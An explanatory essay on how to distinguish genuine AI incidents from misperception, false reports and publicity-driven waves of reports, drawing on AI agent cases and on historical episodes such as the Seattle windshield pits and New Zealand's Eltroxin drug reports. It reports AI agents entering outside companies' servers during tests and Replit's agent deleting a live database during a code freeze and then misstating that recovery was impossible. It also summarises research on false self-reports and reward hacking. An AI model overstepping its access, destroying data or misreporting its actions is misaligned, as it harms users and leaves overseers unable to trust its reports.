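# Telling real AI incidents from misperception and waves of reports

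## How AI incidents are reported and why a surge is hard to read

AI incident reporting means collecting accounts of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Researchers, regulators, AI companies and the people who run news databases all do this in some form, and they use the reports to judge which systems need repair, restriction or investigation. Aviation and medicine have long done the same for crashes and drug reactions.

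One such collection, kept by a British project called the Loss of Control Observatory, grew very fast in the summer of 2026. The project searches the social network X for posts about AI systems that ignored, deceived or worked around their users. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), it counted 306 incidents in July, nearly double the June figure, and its daily rate over the thirty days to 7 August passed the previous peak, from March. AI agents (systems that take actions with software tools as well as answering questions) also did break into an outside company in July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models it was testing had entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

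The break-in and the Observatory's record count provide little evidence for each other. OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test, and the study behind the Observatory, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), describes a method that excludes test events. Security staff at the two companies found the break-in by monitoring their own systems, not by reading X. If the break-in and the count are linked, publicity may be the reason. Hugging Face first disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) by the think tank IST, and 23 of the 30 days in the Observatory's record period fell on or after that date. The news gave anyone with an AI agent a fresh reason to check what it was doing and post about it. Alternatively, agents may have misbehaved more that month, and the count is consistent with either explanation.

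### Reports, incidents and two ways to be wrong

A report is a statement that an incident occurred. A striking incident attracts many posts, so the number of reports can differ a good deal from the number of incidents. In the Observatory's first five months of data, 895 credible-looking posts described 698 separate incidents. The table below defines the basic terms, using the example of an imaginary coding agent that writes and runs programs on its customers' computers.

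| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report | One source's statement that an AI system did something harmful or unwanted | A customer posts that the agent deleted a folder of photographs |
| Incident | A specific event in which an AI system played a causal part in harm or near harm | The deletion itself, however many people post about it |
| Near harm | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The agent issues the delete command and a permission setting blocks it |
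| Surge | A sharp rise in the number of reports, whatever its cause | Posts about deleted files go from 20 a week to 80 |
| False alarm | Treating a report as a real incident when it is not one | The company withdraws the agent, then learns that the customer's backup program removed the folder |
| Miss | Dismissing, or never receiving, a report of a real incident | Support staff blame the customer, but the agent did delete the folder |
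| Base rate | How often the event occurs among all uses of the system, before anyone considers a report | The agent deletes the wrong files in one session out of 10,000 |
| Denominator | The amount of use by which one divides a count of incidents | The 10 million sessions that customers ran that month |

Safety engineers usually call a near harm a "near miss". A "miss" in the table is unrelated and means a failure by the people handling reports.

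Organisations that count incidents disagree about whether to include near harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses "incident" only for events in which harm occurred and, in *Name it to tame it*, uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes both alleged harm and near harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also covers both, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The Observatory requires clear evidence of an AI system covertly pursuing a goal its user did not set, or of related behaviour such as disobeying an instruction, whether or not harm occurred. So the blocked deletion in the table could be counted in some totals but not others.

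### Four routes from event to count

The best-known public collections of AI incidents rely mainly on the news. Editors at the AI Incident Database attach press stories to a numbered record for each event, while the OECD runs a mostly automated tracker, which was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025 according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. News coverage tends to capture harms with a victim and a story, and to miss technical failures that no journalist would write up. Incidents can also enter the record years late. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 records that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, including one about an allegedly wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. The same batch has a cluster of cases from Kosovo because Atherton, the database's lead editor, noticed some election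 fakes there and searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. A change in what he reads can shift the database's totals, since it credits him personally with 902 new incidents and all its anonymous contributors together with 156.

Social media monitoring gets closer to ordinary users. The Observatory's software collects posts that include a screenshot or a link to a shared conversation, and a language model scores each one for evidence. This method tends to catch small technical failures, potentially within minutes, and to miss whatever users do not notice or choose not to post. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) points out that most of the people whose posts entered the 2026 count were software developers using AI at work. A clerk whose AI assistant quietly altered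 a benefits file would probably not have posted a screenshot on X.

The law requires some reports. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents. Mandatory reporting tends to capture grave events that a company would rather keep quiet, but miss those that fall below the legal threshold or that the company never detected. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also object that it is too slow, because an emergency response may need information within hours. The Georgetown research centre CSET compared mandatory reporting, voluntary reporting and reporting by the public, and judged each inadequate alone. It found that relying on voluntary reports in healthcare had left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare.

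The remaining route is disclosure by the companies that build or run the systems. Their logs can record actions that no user saw, and the companies know how much their systems are used. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, making up three incidents, in which its Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. That is about one run in 23,500. Neither a newspaper nor a search of X can supply such a rate, because neither has the total number of runs. The rate is for cybersecurity tests and should not be applied to office work. Disclosure tends to capture well-documented events and miss those that a company does not look for or chooses not to publish. The number of missed events may be large. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour.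 Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes its description of the problem as "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". It is unclear how many of those episodes would qualify as incidents.

Reports from one route can also reappear in another. When newspapers covered the Observatory's July figures, the OECD's automated monitor recorded the coverage as a separate incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The tracker described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and reclassifies them with language models. Two charts that rise together may therefore include the same events.

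### Four causes of a surge

The most alarming explanation for a surge is that the systems fail in a larger share of uses. A new model may be more persistent, or an update may give a model wider permissions. IST recounts that earlier OpenAI models encountered a weakness in a test environment but gave up trying to exploit it, and that a later model exploited the same weakness.

Growth in use also raises the raw count of incidents, even when the product hasn't changed. For this reason, aviation safety figures are adjusted for the distance people fly. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, a figure that the AI Incident Database cites as a model for its own field. A count of deaths alone would understate that improvement because people were flying more miles over that period. For AI agents, the comparable adjustment would use the number of sessions, but the companies hold those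 counts and a monitor of public posts has to work without them.

The count also depends on the chance that a failure is reported. Eastern Eye explains that a failure enters the Observatory's count only if somebody notices it, recognises it as significant and says so publicly. Suppose that users of the imaginary coding agent notice 40 per cent of its failures, recognise 40 per cent of those as significant, and report half of those publicly. The chance of a report is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 8 per cent. Now suppose a break-in by AI agents fills the news, users grow more watchful, and the first two figures rise to 60 per cent. The chance of a report becomes 18 per cent. Reports of real failures more than double, although the number of failures is unchanged. Anthropic's review shows the same effect inside a company. The earliest of the runs it found dated from April, but they entered the public record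 only after the company went looking in July.

Finally, more of the reports may be wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways a post can mislead them: someone may have doctored the screenshot, someone may have exaggerated what happened, an ordinary software error may look like deceit, or a transcript from an experiment may be mistaken for an event in real use. Their scoring instructions lower the scores of all four kinds of post, but the researchers accept that some will get through.

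These causes fit into one identity:

reports = use × (failure rate × chance a failure is reported + rate of false reports)

Here, "use" means the number of sessions, and both rates are per session. The identity is true by definition, provided that each failure counts at most once. If nobody has merged duplicate posts, the "chance" becomes the average number of reports per failure, which can reach thousands for a famous failure.

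Some invented figures for the coding agent show the difficulty. In an ordinary month, there are 100 reports about it. In each of the other rows, only one cause has changed, by just enough to double the total.

| Month | Sessions | Failures per million sessions | Chance a failure is reported | False reports per million sessions | Actual failures | True reports | False reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
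| Ordinary | 10 million | 100 | 8% | 2 | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| More failures per use | 10 million | 225 | 8% | 2 | 2,250 | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| More use | 20 million | 100 | 8% | 2 | 2,000 | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| More noticing and reporting | 10 million | 100 | 18% | 2 | 1,000 | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| More false reports | 10 million | 100 | 8% | 12 | 1,000 | 80 | 120 | 200 |

Somebody who sees only the last column cannot tell the four surges apart, because that single number depends on four unknowns. Checking every report would reveal the surge of false ones, since only 80 of the 200 would be true, and a session count from the company would reveal the growth in use. Even with both, a product that has become more than twice as dangerous would produce the same figures as one whose users have become more observant. Each would show 10 million sessions, 180 true reports and 20 false ones. Telling those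 two apart requires finding failures that nobody reported, for example by searching a sample of the agent's logs.

In real surges, the causes change together and their effects multiply. Even with no false reports, the count doubles if use, failure rate and chance of reporting each rise by 26 per cent. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that an earlier rise in their count may reflect a change in how the systems behave or wider use of agents, but could also reflect more attention to the subject. Failures can also rise while the count stays flat. If the coding agent's failure rate doubled while its users, tired of complaining, became half as likely to report a failure, the count would stay at 100 even though actual failures rose from 1,000 to 2,000.

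The right response depends heavily on the cause of the surge. If the failure rate has risen, the next step is to find out what changed in the product, and perhaps to withdraw it. If use has doubled, the product is no worse than before, but twice as many people are losing files. If users are only noticing more of the failures, there is still reason for concern, because the failures were there all along and, in the example, 820 out of 1,000 still go unreported. If the surge comes from false reports, the record needs correcting, and a regulator who banned the agent because of it would take a tool away from its users over failures that mostly did not happen.

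In the first days of a surge, the people who must respond seldom have the session counts, the logs or the time to check each report. They may miss a real problem if they wait for this evidence, or raise a false alarm if they act without it. Regulators and the people who run incident databases therefore have to decide what to do before they know what caused the surge.

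## How a sincere user can report something that did not happen

False reports in a surge can come from honest users. Several steps separate an event from a post about it, and a mistake at any of them can produce a report of something that never happened.

The imaginary customer's photographs vanished because her backup program removed the folder. That morning she had asked the coding agent to tidy a project, and its last message was "Cleaned up unused files". The agent had removed only a few temporary files, but the message did not name them, so it could equally have described the loss of the photographs. She had read about agents that delete things, so she suspected the agent first. She asked why it had deleted her photographs, and it apologised for deleting them. She posted a screenshot of the apology, and a stranger shared it with the comment that an AI had confessed to wiping a family's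 photographs and covering its tracks. Everyone involved was sincere, but an ambiguous message, an expectation, a wrong interpretation and a retelling turned a backup fault into a report of deliberate, concealed deletion.

### Lights in the sky

Psychologists and folklorists have studied much the same sequence in people who report strange lights at night. The most useful cases are those where investigators know what the witnesses were looking at. On 3 March 1968 a Soviet Moon probe, Zond IV, fell back into the atmosphere over the United States and burned up about a hundred miles above the ground. Seventy-eight people reported it to the US Air Force, and Bullard's *Calibrating the Instrument* compares their accounts with the known event. Most accurately described a cluster of glittering sparks that crossed the sky silently in a straight line. A few described a craft. One witness reported a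 fat cigar made of riveted metal sheets, with lit square windows, barely a thousand feet up, which is about 500 times too low. Because all 78 had chosen to write to the Air Force, we can't use their reports to estimate what share of everyone who looked up that night saw windows. But the reports show that one stimulus can produce both accurate and wildly inaccurate accounts, and that the inaccurate ones can be full of detail.

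Frohlich, Christov-Moore and Reggente (2025) point out in *Predictive processing frameworks for perception can explain recent drone sightings* that a light in a dark sky looks like a dot, without shape or texture, against an empty background, and that its source may be metres or light years away. The same dot could be a drone, an approaching airliner or Jupiter, so observers rely on their expectations to identify it. *A Civilian Astronomer's Guide to UAP Research* (2024) explains that people often judge an object's distance by first assuming what it is. Somebody who mistakes a distant airliner for a small drone will therefore think it is nearby, and its apparent closeness will seem to confirm that it is a drone. Frohlich and colleagues wrote about the sightings over New Jersey in late 2024. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test it with an experiment.

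Memory and conversation change the account further. Bullard describes remembering as a reconstruction that the witness keeps revising after hearing from other people. Researchers who studied stories passed from person to person found that minor details drop out, striking ones gain emphasis, and the rest shifts towards what the hearers already believe.

Chat transcripts also contain few cues. The words "I deleted the files" look the same whether they are a true record, an error, a line in a role-play or an answer to a leading question. But while nobody can recover what a witness in 1968 saw, a user can save a transcript, other people can read what came before the alarming line, and the company can compare the transcript with a log of the commands that the agent ran. Shaffer Shane and colleagues regard a link to a shared conversation as stronger evidence than a screenshot, because users cannot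 doctor it and it shows much more of the exchange. Investigators can therefore often establish what an AI system wrote.

In another respect, the AI user is worse off than someone who sees a light, because a chatbot answers questions and the wording of a question can lead it to give the confirmation the user expected.

### Errors, prompts, fakes and a thought experiment

When software does damage, an ordinary error can look deliberate. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's database and told him he could not restore it, when in fact he could. The news site LatestLY reported in its headline that the agent had gone rogue and lied about the procedure. But a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, and language models often make false statements about software without any sign of knowing better. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes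 this case, and another in which Google's Gemini command-line agent deleted a user's files, as agents making mistakes.

Several other kinds of mistaken report came from a single website. Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion, declared humanity obsolete and begun inventing a private language, and screenshots spread worldwide. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of this the agents had done unprompted. The software behind them activates each agent on a timer, typically every four hours or more. An unprompted agent should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while a person telling it to post immediately would make the intervals less regular. Li measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An account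 that posts every four hours, give or take a few minutes, scores close to zero. A score above 1 means that the gaps vary by more than their average length.

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8 per cent scored above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence. The rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral themes and found that none started with a clearly autonomous account. Four came from accounts with irregular timing, one came from the platform's design, and one had mixed origins.

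The timing test is indirect. An agent running on a laptop that its owner closes at night would also post irregularly, and Li's separate check for promotional and task-like wording showed no relation to the timing scores. Even where the test is right, it shows only that somebody prompted the agent, and the model may still have written the words. But it does undermine the claim that made the posts famous, that the agents had come up with these things by themselves.

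Some posts may have had no AI behind them. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher investigated the most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps. The third showed a post that did not exist on Moltbook, so anyone who shared it in good faith was spreading a fake. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz told Fortune (2026) a few days later that he could have posed as any agent on the site, and that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.6 million registered agents.

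Dismissing everything about Moltbook once the religion looked staged would have been a mistake. Nagli had also gained access to users' private messages and email addresses, which was a serious failure. As Li notes, tens of thousands of agents were reading and answering one another, on a scale no earlier experiment had reached.

As people retell a test, they can also start to describe it as a real event. In the best-known case, there had not even been a test. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. When its operator withheld permission to strike, the drone killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator was using. The society published a summary, news organisations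 around the world repeated it, and the Air Force denied having run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment nobody had run. He still considered the outcome plausible, and he may have been right, but the story had spread as the result of an actual test.

Accounts of genuine experiments can be similarly misleading if they leave out the set-up. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who take the risk of scheming seriously, list the criticism that some laboratory scenarios push a model towards unethical behaviour. Such a test may show that a model can deceive under conditions arranged to encourage it. A post that begins "AI caught deceiving its makers" will probably not mention those conditions.

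### Why a model's confession is weak evidence

The agent's admission to the customer with the missing photographs was weaker evidence than it seemed, because an agent generates its answer to "Why did you do that?" only when asked. If the conversation includes a record of the commands it ran, the model can often describe them correctly, but it has no comparable record of its reasons. Although many models write out their reasoning before they act, this text can omit what influenced the action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints to the answer in a question. The models used the hints but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

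People are not very good at explaining their own choices. In "choice blindness" experiments, volunteers pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other photograph. Many then explain why they preferred the face they had rejected. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a later analysis found few systematic differences between these explanations and those people gave for their real choices.

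*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a close equivalent for machines. The experimenters showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then inserted a random word as if the model had replied with it. When they asked whether it had meant to say that word, it typically answered, correctly, that this was an accident. In other trials, they also added the word to the model's internal activity while it processed the sentence. The model then disowned the word less often, and in the examples shown, it claimed to have intended the word and made up a reason for thinking of it. Adding the word to its internal activity after the reply had no such effect, so the model's answer did depend partly on its earlier internal state.

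Models also confess to things they have not done. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, questioned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B about four habits, such as inventing citations, that nobody had trained it to have. It falsely confessed on 7 or 8 of the 40 questions about each. It said yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective" but no when asked about a "secret objective". They put the same questions to a version that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored it. That version denied the training and confessed to a secret plan to take over the world, which it did not have. Llama 3.3 is an old model. Two newer Qwen models falsely confessed on at most one question in 40, so false confessions may be becoming less common, at least when the questions are neutral.

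An upset user's question usually assumes something about what happened. "Why did you delete my photographs?" assumes that the model deleted them. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models made more errors when the user added a false belief to the question, for example that the capital of France is London. The study tested factual questions, not accusations, so applying its finding here is an inference.

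Other wording in the conversation can also change what a model says about itself. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models an impossible task and required them to rate their own distress from 1 to 7 with every action. Some runs included a tool that was described as returning the model to a neutral state but did nothing to the task. Immediately after using it, the models rated their distress 1.17 points lower on average, and further tests pointed to the tool's description as the main cause. None of the 200 runs succeeded, but anyone who read the ratings as a progress report would have concluded that things were improving.

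An AI agent's denial of wrongdoing deserves no more trust than its confession. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would misbehave in situations such as a user objecting to a correct answer, then measured how often they did. Across nine sets of tests, the correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But the models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28, so they seem to have been drawing on a general idea of how AI systems behave. They also predicted that they would behave harmfully about 15 percentage points less often than a generic agent. Larger models were no better at predicting their own behaviour. The study tested forecasts, and an agent explaining a past action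 can at least draw on the conversation, but the results give little reason to clear an agent because it denies wrongdoing.

Other evidence suggests that models can sometimes report on themselves accurately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that the company trained to file a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. The training rewarded that report for honesty alone, so admitting a fault carried no penalty. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without admitting it in 4.4 per cent of cases on average, mostly because it had not detected its mistake. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) also found that prolonged training on a decision task could lead models to report their learned preferences accurately, and that measurements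 of a model's internal workings helped to tell accurate reporters from inaccurate ones.

A model's self-reports can be useful evidence when developers train it to make them and test them against known facts. OpenAI calls its method for doing this a proof of concept. The method shows whether the model broke an instruction but provides much less information about why. An ordinary agent's apology, prompted by a customer after an accident, is not backed by such training or testing.

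### The Replit database

Jason Lemkin, the software investor who was the customer in the Replit case, had been building an app with the company's agent for nine days and had told it to freeze the code, meaning to change nothing. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), when Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run commands without permission, panicked when its database queries came back empty, and "destroyed months of work in seconds". Tom's Hardware reports that when prompted to score its own behaviour, the agent gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of catastrophe.

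Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a public post on 20 July 2025, which NDTV reproduces, and called it unacceptable. His account is much stronger evidence than the agent's because he could check the company's systems and had no obvious reason to invent a failure of his own product.

Other parts of the agent's account were wrong. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. He could have checked the claim at once, because Replit's guide, quoted by The Stack, already stated that a rollback reverses database changes. The agent's reference to "months of work" is also hard to reconcile with nine days of building and a successful recovery. The false statement about the rollback was arguably more dangerous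 than the deletion, since a customer who believed it might have given up on data he could have restored in minutes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him.

Anyone who accepted the agent's whole confession would have believed that the data was permanently lost and that the agent had panicked. The data had come back, and software does not panic, but anyone who dismissed the story for those reasons would have missed that an agent did delete live data during a freeze.

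The agent attributed the deletion to the empty queries. This might be correct, but its own explanation is poor evidence. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes a better test, in which investigators restore the agent to its exact state before the action and run it again, changing only the suspected cause. As an invented example, suppose Replit had done this 100 times with empty query results and 100 times with normal ones, and the agent had deleted the data 40 times with empty results and twice with normal ones. The empty results would then be a cause, but this would not show panic or an intention to do harm. To learn about intention, investigators would have to change other conditions. They could block the deletion with a permission setting and see whether the agent looks for another route, or make its logs suggest that nobody is watching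 and see whether it behaves differently.

Whether the event happened, whether the AI caused it, and whether the AI intended it are therefore separate questions that need separate evidence. Investigators can check the state of the database to see whether the event happened, and a log of commands to see whether the AI caused it. Determining intent usually requires experiments like these.

| Claim | Did it happen? | Did the AI cause it? | Did the AI intend it? |
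|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted live data | Yes | Yes, as the company confirmed | Unknown |
| Replit's agent misled Lemkin about the rollback | Yes | Yes | Unknown, and ignorance would explain it |
| Moltbook agents sought private channels (three screenshots) | One post never existed | Doubtful for the other two, which led to people marketing apps | No evidence that they did |
| A simulated drone killed its operator | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |

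Much can be done without knowing whether the agent made a mistake or schemed. Replit's CEO, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate the databases customers experiment on from the live ones, which protects customers in either case. Intent matters more for whether that barrier will keep working, because an agent that deletes data by mistake will probably stop at it, while one pursuing its own goal may look for a way around it.

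## How publicity turns scattered reports into a wave

A reporting wave is a surge of reports that grows at least partly out of earlier reports and publicity. The customer who wrongly blamed the coding agent for her missing photographs could start one with a single report. After her screenshot spread, other customers would check their own folders, and some would find files missing, because people often lose files and the agent does occasionally delete the wrong ones. Their posts would then lead more customers to check.

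Waves tend to follow a common course. A striking story leads people to inspect something they had been ignoring, and they find faults that may have been there for months. Somebody gives them a place to report, such as a telephone line or a web form, so complaints they would once have made only to a friend are now counted. The count becomes news, as the Loss of Control Observatory's total for July 2026 did, and the coverage leads more people to look. Reports decline once most people with something to report have done so, or once the subject stops being news.

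Publicity can also change what people say about the past. In September 1944 a newspaper in Mattoon, Illinois, reported that a prowler had sprayed gas at a woman and her daughter in their home. Two other families then told police that their homes had been attacked in a similar way shortly before, according to *Mass Delusions and Hysterias* (Bartholomew and Goode, 2000), which considers all the attacks imaginary. Anyone who plotted the attacks by when they supposedly happened would see a cluster that began before the newspaper story, and might conclude that publicity had nothing to do with it. Plotting them by when they were reported would show that the cluster began after the story.

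Reports increase after publicity, an effect called stimulated reporting. The additional reports include true ones as well as false ones, because users who are watching for failures notice more of the real ones.

### Windshields in Seattle

In March 1954, Seattle's newspapers reported that something was damaging car windshields in a city 80 miles to the north. Police there suspected vandals. The reports moved south, and on 14 April *Windshield Cracking Spreads To 3rd County in Washington* (1954), in The Oregon Statesman, reported 500 or more damaged cars in several towns. Officials were still looking for someone with a weapon, and had concluded that the culprits must be shooting from the sidewalk or using a missile that flew in a curve.

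The damage appeared in Seattle that evening. According to Seattle Met (2020), there were three pitted cars at one street corner at six o'clock, and another report came from Greenwood Avenue at nine. Drivers soon began flagging down patrolmen to show them their windshields. The next day the mayor asked President Eisenhower for help, and police answered 242 calls about more than 3,000 vehicles, since some callers reported whole parking lots. Police logged 46 claims on 16 April, ten on 17 April and none after that. Bartholomew and Goode take these counts from a study by the sociologists Nahum Medalia and Otto Larsen.

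The pits were real, but people disagreed about what had caused them. Theories included sand-flea eggs hatching in the glass, a powerful Navy radio transmitter and, most popular of all, fallout from US hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific. Scientists at the University of Washington identified the sooty grains that people were finding on the glass as particles from burning coal, which had been settling on Seattle for years and could not pit a windshield. They attributed the pits to small objects hitting the glass in normal driving. People were noticing this ordinary damage because they had started examining their windshields.

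The strongest evidence came from car lots, where police found pits on the older cars but not on the new ones, according to Improbable Research's *History of mystery pits* (2008). Anything that fell from the sky that week would have hit both. The same page mentions a few copycat vandals, so publicity probably caused a little real damage as well as many reports.

Some of the other tests that week had no such comparison. Slater recounts in *What really happened in the case of the Great Seattle Windshield Mystery* that the county sheriff and his deputies examined 15,000 vehicles and concluded that ordinary road use could not explain the damage. But they do not seem to have known how many pits 15,000 cars would have had a month earlier. Police in Anacortes left a sheet of glass on the roof of their station. It stayed clean for two days and had two pits on the third, which must have looked like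 confirmation. To interpret the pits, they would have needed to know how often glass on that roof got pitted in an ordinary week.

Medalia and Larsen (1958), in *Diffusion and Belief in a Collective Delusion*, treated the episode as a reaction to the bomb tests. They suggested that it ended quickly because the pits gave people's dread of the bomb an outlet. In their account, people had felt that something was bound to happen, and could now believe that it had happened and the threat had passed. Calling the police also let people feel that they were doing something. This explanation is possible but hard to test. A more ordinary one is that drivers only needed to inspect their windshields once, and most of those who were going to look had done so by 17 April.

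### Drones over New Jersey

Seventy years later, officials facing a similar wave could compare the reports with radar and flight-tracking data. On 18 November 2024, New Jersey's reporting system for suspicious activity received several reports of unidentified drones near critical infrastructure. The FBI opened an investigation on 20 November, and the aviation regulator, the FAA, banned drones over a military site, Picatinny Arsenal, and then over Donald Trump's golf club at Bedminster. The 911 emergency centres were soon receiving so many calls about drones that the FBI opened a separate tip line on 3 December. Officials at a White House (2024) briefing said that by 14 December the FBI had received about 5,000 tips and judged fewer than 100 worth investigating further.

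The tip line makes the total hard to compare with earlier numbers. Before it opened, a resident who wanted to report a strange light had to call 911 or the local police, which many people would hesitate to do. Some of the 5,000 tips may therefore describe the kind of thing people had seen for years but not reported.

The FBI mapped the sightings and found that they were densest under the approach paths to Newark, JFK and LaGuardia airports. This alone is weaker evidence than it sounds that people were seeing ordinary planes, because many people live under those paths and reports of almost anything would be dense there. But observers on the ground and radar analysis also indicated that every large fixed-wing "drone" was a crewed aircraft. The FAA saw no increase in reports from pilots or airports, according to Flying's *Officials Believe Many Drone Sightings Are ‘Cases of Mistaken Identity’*.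 Pilots coming in to land would have been closest to any drones on those paths.

The Black Vault, a website that obtains government records, published a Department of Homeland Security briefing on four cases that show how the mistakes happened. In one, observers thought they saw three drones hovering close to a medical helicopter, which abandoned its landing and had to find another site. Three airliners were flying in line towards the observers at the time, and an aircraft flying straight at an observer seems to hang still. In another, a witness described an object that dipped, rose and sprayed grey mist. Analysts identified it as a small propeller plane in turbulence, with condensation trailing from its wingtips. The Black Vault points out that officials may have chosen these four cases because they were easy to explain, so the cases are weak evidence about the other tips.

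The 2 per cent of tips classed as "leads" deserved more work but were not necessarily true, and many of the other 98 per cent may have been accurate. *Drone updates* (Thomas, Shalvey and colleagues, 2024) quotes the agencies' joint statement, which listed lawful commercial, hobbyist and police drones among the things people had seen, alongside planes, helicopters and stars. Someone who saw a hobbyist's drone and reported a drone was right, even though there was no incident.

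Some sightings remained unexplained. Trained security staff saw drones over Picatinny Arsenal and a naval weapons station, and the Defense Department official at the briefing accepted those sightings as confirmed. Nobody had found the operators or the launch sites, and the official said repeatedly that the military did not know what the drones were doing there. An FBI official separated the first sightings in November from the much larger number that followed. The distinction matters because an explanation of the 5,000 tips may not explain the few reports that started the wave.

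### A thyroid drug with a new formula

About 70,000 New Zealanders were taking Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet, when its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, moved production from Canada to Germany in 2007. The active ingredient stayed the same, but the other ingredients and the tablet's appearance changed. There had been 14 reports of adverse reactions to the old version in 30 years, compared with more than 1,400 for the new one in 18 months.

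The timing of the reports suggests that publicity played a part. The first arrived in October 2007, but 251 of the 294 received by July 2008 came after the press had taken up the story. Reports peaked at 492 in September 2008, when the story was on national television, and fell to 21 in November, after the authorities had announced that patients could have another brand. Reporting was also higher in regions with more coverage. The Auckland region, where the media covered the story less, had 31 per cent of the population and 16 per cent of the reports. Three regions where local newspapers covered it heavily had 22 per cent of the population and 41 per cent of the reports, so people there were about 3.6 times as likely to report as people in Auckland. However, newspapers may have covered the story more where more patients were already complaining, and a pharmacist in one of the three regions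 had been campaigning about the drug.

In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues looked for a more specific effect of the coverage by comparing adverse event reports in the month before and the month after each of three television news items. They also counted seven symptoms that the items had mentioned.

| Television item | Median reports a day, month before | Median reports a day, month after | Symptoms mentioned on air |
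|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 13.5 | Rose more than reports overall |
| Second | 6 | 18.5 | Only these rose significantly |
| Third | 12 | 15.5 (not a significant rise) | One of the two rose significantly |

Reports of the symptoms named on television rose most just after the broadcasts, which the tablets alone don't obviously explain. This is good evidence that coverage influenced what people reported, but it doesn't show how. Some viewers may have started to feel ill because they expected to, which doctors call a nocebo effect. Others may have blamed the tablet for an existing headache. But a patient who had suffered from a real side effect for months could also have learned from the broadcast that it was worth reporting, and her report would look the same in the data.

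Publicity has increased reports about drugs other than Eltroxin. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* found that when New Zealand switched patients to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine, reports averaged 6 a month before any coverage, 25.5 after newspaper stories and 79 in the months when television covered it. Television coverage came after the newspaper stories, so those stories may explain part of the later increase. Publicity about a real but rare danger has a similar effect. *Media coverage of COVID-19 vaccination-associated cerebral venous sinus thrombosis* describes a surge of headache patients at a hospital emergency room in Essen after German media reported in March 2021 that a COVID-19 vaccine might cause clots in the veins of the brain.

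Independent tests found that the new Eltroxin contained the right amount of the hormone and was bioequivalent to the old version, meaning that on average the body absorbed the same dose from both. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2009), in *Thyroxine*, attributed the surge largely to the media, the campaigning pharmacist and patients' anxieties. Several readers objected. One pointed out that the manufacturer's comparison had used 35 healthy volunteers and was not designed to detect side effects. The pharmacist replied that the comparison had used European tablets, whereas New Zealand's patients had been taking Canadian ones.

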